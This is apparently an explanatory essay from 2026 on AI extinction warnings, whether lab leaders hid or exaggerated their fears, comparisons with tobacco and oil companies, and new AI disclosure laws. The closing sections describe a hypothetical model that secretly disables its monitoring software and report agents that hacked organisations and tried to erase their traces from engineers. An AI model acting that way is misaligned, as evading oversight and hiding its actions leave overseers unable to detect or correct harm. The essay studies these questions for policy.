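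If Marks is right that senior people are more worried, Coxon can't be dismissed on the grounds that the fear is a fashion among young researchers who know little about how the companies work. The executives who speak to the press would also be more worried than the staff who were causing the alarm, which is roughly what Coxon alleged. But Marks reported an impression, not survey results. Senior people may also be more worried because the founders hired people who shared their fears, in which case their seniority is no further evidence that the fears are justified.

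Many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or a calculated piece of fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Yet his figure was an ordinary one in his field, as far as anyone can compare estimates of different things:

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine-learning researcher, 2022 survey | 5% | Extinction or something similarly severe | No date |
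| The same survey, asked about losing control of AI | 10% | The same | No date |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | About thirty years |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Extinction | No date |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | No date |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | The death of all humans | Ten years |

Hubinger's estimate stands out for its deadline and its plain words more than for its size.

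People at OpenAI also spoke out. Two days before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had published an essay describing this as "a time that calls for extreme caution". He thought it risky to race towards AI that builds better versions of itself, and favoured both a voluntary slowdown and binding rules. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's posts, wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". Two members of OpenAI's safety staff, also speaking in a personal capacity, said the laboratories should slow down. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that people at Google DeepMind joined in.

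As organisations, the companies said much less. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to several news outlets. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters about a mathematical result and told them that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. The two companies' official statements and their researchers' posts that week showed the gap that Coxon had described.

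### "I agree with Jacob"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) quotes him as believing that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also warned that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

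The next day, paddo reports, he told CNN: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Coxon and Amodei disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that a solution might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that nobody should launch the last stage of the race "from a private company's Slack". Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean "halting model training or technical progress". Paddo concludes that Amodei accepted the diagnosis but restated the argument for building AI anyway, so the real dispute was over who should be in control. This seems right, though agreeing to a slower pace is still a concession from a company about to sell shares to the public.

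In a television interview broadcast the same day, Amodei went further than Coxon had. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying "For too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI. Chief executives rarely say this about their own industry. But Amodei has always presented Anthropic as the exception, so he may have meant his competitors. If he meant to include himself, he would need to say which of his own statements were untrue.

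### What Coxon did not show

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon gave the public nothing to act on. Coxon published no emails or screenshots, and named no project that should stop and no leader who had ignored a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and expected this to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing that was not already public.

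Coxon more or less confirmed this. In an interview with Mills (2026), published as *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought the company was sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped justify pressing on. Readers of his first post, in which he said neither company was acting responsibly, would have expected him to know of something worse.

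Coxon's critics were right about misconduct, but his central claim was about what people believe, and he had witnesses for that. Hubinger and Marks confirmed in their own names that the belief was real and common. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, joined Marks in calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Neither Coxon nor these three named an executive who had said one thing to the press and another in private. Coxon could have described such a conversation without revealing technical secrets, although he might have broken a promise of confidentiality. The fear is therefore well attested, but the claim that executives spoke differently in public and in private rests largely on his word.

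Axios offers some outside support. It says its reporters spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies, who "sounded increasingly spooked". The reporters also warned that such claims were vague and impossible to validate.

Coxon had also spent only four months at Anthropic, he told Mills. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could reach such a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Even four months is a short time in which to learn what a company's senior people say privately, though he had spent more than two years at OpenAI. But his early departure also makes him more believable, because Anthropic's shares vest after six months and he left with none, weeks before a public offering that might have made them very valuable. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing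 up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as harshly.

The most basic objection is that a stated probability reports someone's belief and doesn't measure danger the way a car's crash rate does. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, adds that a date makes the claim more demanding. By 2030, AI would have to acquire dangerous abilities, somebody would have to deploy it, and it would have to defeat every safeguard and kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument. A forecaster can't simply multiply four guesses together, because the steps may depend on each other. An AI clever enough to kill everyone would probably also be good at defeating safeguards.

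The belief is still relevant, although these objections count against treating "over 10%" as a scientific finding. If the head of safety at an aircraft manufacturer privately thought the next model had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, passengers would want to know, even if he could not show how he had worked it out.

### The case that the fear is a sales pitch

The computer scientist Cal Newport and Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, are among those who suspect the laboratories of exaggerating. Newport titled one of his posts with an accusation that Anthropic was threatening to kill billions of people, and added that this was not okay. The accusation is hard for the company to answer, because its staff are either knowingly endangering everyone or making claims they don't believe and should stop making.

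The simplest commercial motive for exaggerating the danger is to attract investors, since a machine that might end the world must be very powerful. Coxon resigned, and Hubinger agreed with him, a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares at a price expected to value it at close to $2 trillion. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, accepts that many founders of AI laboratories had these worries long ago, but finds it suspicious that the public is being told they are urgent just as the companies are going to market.

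Benthall also objects that nobody says clearly what the danger is. Risk analysts often multiply three things: the hazard (the chance of the harmful event), the exposure (the value of what the event could destroy) and the vulnerability (how easily the event could destroy it). For extinction, the exposure is every human life from now until the Sun burns out, so almost any hazard, however badly defined, produces an enormous risk. "AI" is a loose name for a hazard, and Marks did not explain what could be similarly bad to extinction, though the usual answer is a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Vague warnings suit a company because regulators cannot test them and events cannot prove them false.

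Another suspected motive for exaggerating the danger is to bring about regulation. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small competitor, so a frightened government might end up protecting them. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) calls the rules that Amodei wants "the kind Anthropic can afford". David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei had already answered the charge in 2025, noting that the Californian AI law his company supported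 exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up would lose that exemption, though, if it grew large enough to be a serious rival.

Katja Grace, the researcher who was arguing with worried Californians in 2009, replies that the idea of extinction from AI is older than the companies. They therefore didn't invent it, but they could still use it to sell their products. Legg is the clearest counterexample to the claim that they did, because his 2011 estimates were more likely to put off recruits to DeepMind than to attract customers.

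The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a different argument: most large technology companies deny the risk. If talk of extinction sold AI, we would expect Nvidia and Meta to use it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips for nearly everyone's models, has instead quarrelled with Amodei for years over such warnings, and Yann LeCun dismissed the danger as "complete B.S." while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Investors with a great deal of money in AI, such as Andreessen, have also argued that it is harmless.

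Lovely's argument is weaker against Anthropic, which sells itself as the careful laboratory and so needs people to believe AI is dangerous. But that fear can also hurt Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and he quoted the builders' own admissions in support. Such a law would end Anthropic's business. The company may have judged that the bill would never pass, but provoking it in the month before a share sale would still be strange.

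In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) calls the claim of imminent extinction "absolutely preposterous" and thinks Coxon was influenced by a deluded industry. On this view, the executives' fear is sincere but mistaken, so they neither hid it nor invented it. People tend to become surer of a belief when they spend every day with colleagues who share it, and the laboratories recruited many of their early staff from a small circle of believers. However, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became worried late, after long careers outside that circle.

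### Why people outside the companies softened their words too

People who worked on AI safety were also accused of saying less than they believed. In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran a small AI company and campaigned for a halt to the AI race, published an essay with Gabriel Alfour called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They accused these people of privately expecting a catastrophe while recommending only modest measures in public. The safety workers wanted to keep their influence with companies and governments, but Leahy and Alfour thought candour was more valuable, because politicians could not respond to a danger that experts would not describe.

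Nate Soares of MIRI made a friendlier version of the same complaint in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He urged people, especially those working on AI policy, to say what they actually believed "loudly and often". Many of them had learned to talk about biological weapons, cyberattacks or job losses, and to mention extinction only briefly or with an apology. Soares argued that this backfires, because listeners notice the embarrassment and conclude there is something to be embarrassed about. He said they respond differently when the same claim is made calmly, as a sensible view that many scientists hold. His evidence was mostly his own experience of such conversations, but MIRI's success with officials after 2023 is consistent with his argument.

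Advocates who talked about bioweapons rather than superintelligence had reasons much like those of DeepMind's founders, who had talked about neuroscience and games because AGI sounded mad. A policy adviser who is laughed out of one meeting may not get another. Some advocates also thought that a modest law was better than none, and that officials would more readily pass one against bioweapons than against superintelligence. This tactic is reasonable and need not involve lying, since a person who fears both can choose to talk about the one the listener will take seriously. It becomes misleading when the listener asks for the speaker's greatest worry and hears a more presentable one, as Blumenthal did from Altman.

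People commonly soften a belief that might make them look foolish. These advocates did so with no product to protect, so softening is not in itself a sign of a commercial cover-up. But it is worse in an executive, because he is imposing the risk on the people he reassures.

### What would settle it

Three explanations remain for how laboratory leaders have talked about extinction: they hid their fear to protect the business, exaggerated it to promote the business, or toned it down to sound respectable.

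Some private records survive from before there was anything to sell, and they are the best evidence that the leaders did not exaggerate the danger. In 2018 Greg Brockman wrote in an email, which he had no reason to expect the public to read, that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". But he was writing to Musk, a donor who was terrified of AI, and might have been telling him what he wanted to hear. That explanation fits Altman less well, because he had published his fears on his blog three months before he proposed a laboratory to Musk. It does not fit Legg at all, because he was answering questions from strangers on a forum.

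To prove that leaders hid their fear, someone would need a message in which an executive gave a markedly higher estimate of the risk than he was giving in public at the time. The emails released in Musk's lawsuit include no such message from 2015, when Altman was, if anything, more alarming in public than in private. No comparable collection exists for the years since ChatGPT, the period Coxon was talking about. Minutes of board meetings or an anonymous internal survey of senior staff would be equally good evidence, and the survey could also test Marks's claim about seniority.

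Leaders' actions reveal less about their beliefs than they seem to. The race argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to keep building AI, though critics often say that nobody who truly feared it would. OpenAI started training its next model nine days before its chief scientist called for caution, which either sincerity or hypocrisy could explain. Only sacrifices help distinguish the two. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 was probably a large sacrifice, which is difficult to explain if the fear was a pose. Its removal of the pledge to pause in 2026 is evidence against sincerity. Its six-week training delay that November shows little, since the shares went up. Support for a law that would stop Anthropic itself, and not just burden its smaller rivals, would be much better evidence than any of these.

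Outsiders can most easily test this by comparing what the leaders told different audiences, and the comparison suggests that they said less than they believed. Altman was plainer with entrepreneurs than with senators. Amodei gave roughly the same probability for years, but in phrases so vague that they could mean almost anything. Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement about extinction, then preferred to compare AI with climate change. All three acknowledged the danger publicly, but usually in terms that would not frighten their listeners. When Hubinger finally wrote "kill all humans", he gave a lower probability than the one his chief executive had stated publicly a year earlier, yet it was still news to millions of people.

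## Is the comparison with tobacco and oil companies fair, and what must AI companies now disclose?

Critics who accuse AI companies of hiding what they know sometimes compare them to tobacco and oil companies, which publicly questioned dangers that their own researchers had confirmed. When California's legislators passed an AI disclosure law in 2025, they cited a report that had used the examples of both industries to argue for such a law.

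### What the older industries did

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical research for his employer and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954, R.J. Reynolds and most of its large American competitors published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that there was no proof smoking caused lung cancer, and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health".

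Researchers outside the tobacco industry already had strong evidence that smoking was dangerous. The California report, by Bommasani and colleagues, cites a 1954 American Cancer Society study in which smokers had a 52% higher death rate. The tobacco companies privately paid for research that confirmed the danger, while supporting organisations that made the science look unsettled by calling for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with the attorneys general of 52 states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

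The oil companies were dealing with a forecast. John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer, told a private task force of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risks of climate change.

In 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the global warming projections that Exxon's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison, and they were about as good as those of independent academics. In public, the company called such projections uncertain or speculative. ExxonMobil has replied that people who say "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions. Its scientists had published some of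 their climate research in journals, so the company contradicted its findings more than it hid them.

### Where the likeness fails and where it holds

| | Tobacco | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did leaders deny the danger in public? | Yes | They called it uncertain | Mostly not; several signed a statement about extinction |
| Did internal measurements contradict public claims? | Yes | Yes, according to Supran and colleagues | Somewhat, in one known case |
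| Had the harm already happened? | Yes | At first it was mostly a forecast | Extinction is a forecast, but AI agents have hacked real companies |
| Could outsiders check? | Yes, by studying smokers | Yes, with their own climate models | Only with permission, if the model is unreleased |

The comparison is weakest on denial, because the AI laboratories have publicly acknowledged that their products might be deadly. A tobacco company that behaved like them would have signed a public statement in 1954 that cigarettes might kill its customers and then kept selling cigarettes, which would have been reckless but not a cover-up.

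The known contradiction between private and public figures is also small. Anthropic left a doubt out of its August 2026 statement about how much AI was speeding up its research, whereas Exxon's public doubts conflicted for many years with its scientists' work.

The leaders of AI companies also know less than Exxon's scientists did. Exxon had physical models whose predictions people could later check against measured temperatures, whereas Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster is a personal judgement. An executive who doesn't disclose such a judgement conceals less than one who disputes a measurement, though the public may still want to know it.

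The comparison is fair in that all three industries had a lot of money at stake and their own staff were among the first to learn about the risks. Outsiders are in a worse position with AI than they were with cigarettes, because they cannot test an unreleased model unless the company agrees, whereas epidemiologists could count deaths among smokers without a tobacco company's permission.

The lack of damning public documents from AI companies is weak evidence that none exist. Tobacco companies' internal papers came out mainly through lawsuits, decades after 1954. The available private emails from OpenAI's founders mostly date from before ChatGPT, when there was much less to measure.

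### How California used the history

Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. Bommasani and colleagues compared AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, but wrote that they did not mean to suggest that the companies had the same motives. They noted that many AI companies had called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

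Their argument applied even to companies with good motives. A company that studies its own product usually knows more about the risks than the government does, and has financial reasons to keep quiet. If it withholds what it knows while lawmakers are deciding what to do, the rules will come late or be too weak. After tobacco companies lobbied against anything stronger, the first compulsory warning on American cigarette packs said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". So companies should have to disclose their risk assessments.

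Bommasani and colleagues did not think disclosure was enough, because good evidence about smoking had been public in the 1950s and the companies had drowned it out. They therefore wanted independent experts to check what AI companies said, and legal protection for employees who revealed what the companies left out. They also showed that AI companies disclosed little voluntarily. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks, 31% for openness about their efforts to reduce them, and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

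The report's choice of cases favours its conclusion. The dangers of tobacco and oil were real. The report also describes successful rules on pesticides, buildings and seat belts, but no case in which experts feared a disaster that never came and governments wasted money preventing it. Someone who thinks AI is such a case will not find the history persuasive. But this bias matters less for disclosure than for a ban, because a company whose models are harmless loses little by publishing its tests.

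### What the laws demand

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act borrow much of its wording. The European Union (EU) regulates general-purpose models under its AI Act. The main provisions are:

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties in August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 |
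| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models that may pose "systemic" risks |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus an audit report | A summary of training data; safety frameworks go to regulators |
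| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | "Without undue delay" |
| Protection for employees | Safety staff who report to managers or the authorities | None in this law | As in California | People who report breaches of the Act |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher |

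*California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The AI must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois use the same definition. It fits the dangers that AI companies' founders talk about. A comparable law for tobacco and oil companies would have missed the harms of smoking and climate change, which inspired SB 53, because smoking kills people one at a time and climate change does its damage over decades.

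All three state laws forbid a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. This is the closest any of them comes to banning concealment, but an executive who never mentions extinction has made no false statement, and a vague warning is hard to prove false. The laws also excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

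Anthropic made its August statement about the speed of its research while California's law was in force. To win a case over it, the state's attorney general would have to show that leaving out the doubt misled people about something important. Anthropic could reply that its best estimate really was below two. Nobody else could sue under this part of the law.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must then describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

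*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Under the text from the New York State Senate (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts when a company learns enough to have "a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, so the company cannot wait to report until its investigation is over. A new office in the state's financial regulator will run the system and may write further reporting rules.

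Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that is not the final print, requires the company to show auditors unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the law, though it can make them read the material on its premises. This would give an outsider a right that METR lacked at Anthropic. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company obeys the law and its own framework, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe.

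### Who can speak, and to whom

California now protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This partly meets the demands of the 2024 Right to Warn letter. If an employee shows that the company punished them partly for reporting, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Large companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and show the reports to their directors every quarter.

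The protection covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, not reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say the company objected to their contacts with outside evaluators or safety groups, which this part of the law would not have protected. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, might not have counted as a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations.

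New York's act has no section on employees, but the state's general labour law protects people who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. EU law goes furthest, because it can protect someone who goes to the press after official channels have failed, which is close to what the Right to Warn letter asked for. But the person must be reporting a breach of EU law, and most staff at the leading laboratories work in America or Britain.

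### Europe's first demands

According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU's AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models to test them, and order a company to reduce a risk. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death.

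According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the incidents in which their agents had hacked other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is the kind of checking Bommasani and colleagues wanted, since the regulator did not have to accept the companies' choice of what to reveal.

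The office may lose the legal argument. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found its projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

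### Washington

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 provides that it will give way if that happens. Bommasani and colleagues describe a precedent in tobacco regulation, where weaker federal rules overrode states' attempts to respond more forcefully to the harm from smoking.

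In September 2026 Congress still had only "concepts of a plan" for AI, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. After Coxon's resignation, members proposed a special committee on AI and promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into their systems. But the House had four more days in session before the election, and its Republican leaders planned to vote only on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about taking up AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

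In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Brad Carson (2026), who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that news of an escaped model "should not depend on a company choosing to disclose". He wanted a federal law requiring companies to report incidents during internal testing, preserve the records, and give independent auditors guaranteed access. Amodei and Sam Altman had just agreed to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, but could withdraw it.

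### How much the safety frameworks promise

The state laws allow fines against a large company that breaks its own safety framework, so their effect depends on what the company has promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write them. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

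Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, with quotations and reasons, and had two further researchers review the scores. A company that wrote that it "may" do something scored lower than one that wrote that it would. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

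| | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing them | Reducing them | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The scores are low partly because AI companies have had much less time than airlines to meet the standard. The last row is a fairer target because it contains only promises that at least one company has already made. A company that made all of these promises would score three times the median.

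No company scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of danger it had not considered, and every company scored below 25% for saying how much risk it would accept. Seven had no role for internal auditors. These gaps make it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken its commitments.

The scores measure promises, which companies can break. Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. A company can also do more than it writes down, or promise a test but set the level that counts as dangerous too high. Some scores required judgement, and SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. The study also used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so its scores do not reflect the company's decision in February 2026 to remove its general pledge to pause.

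Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, though they did not show that the law was the cause. In December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its main safety policy. If the fines apply only to the compliance document, a company can limit its promises there and make bolder ones elsewhere.

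### A finding the company would rather not publish

Suppose in February 2028, when all of these laws are in force, a laboratory in San Francisco tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus. Only the laboratory's staff can use the model, and it hasn't hurt anyone.

The company would not have to file an incident report in any of the three states, because a dangerous ability does not count as an incident. It would have to include the finding in its next confidential summary to state officials if it had assessed the virus as a risk of internal use. But it might argue that its own staff were unlikely to make a virus, and leave the finding out. An auditor under the Illinois law might find the test, perhaps months later, but the public would see only a redacted report. The EU's AI Office could demand the result if it knew to ask, though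 it is unclear whether EU rules apply to an unreleased model.

The surest route would be for a member of the safety team to tell California's attorney general, which they could do at once and with legal protection. None of these laws would require the company to tell the public until it released the model. It would then have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, but it could leave out details that might help someone make the virus.

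The result changes if the model, during ordinary work, secretly disables the software that monitors it. The states count this kind of deception as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, as long as it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company would be the first to judge whether the risk had grown enough to count. If it had, the company would have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois, and 15 days to tell California.

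California's version of this clause was already law when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Carson, the agents tried to erase the traces of their actions to keep OpenAI's engineers from finding out. The clause therefore arguably applied, although the state had decided that the attack fell below its reporting threshold. But a report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state would have told the public only through an anonymised yearly summary, the first of which is due in January 2027.
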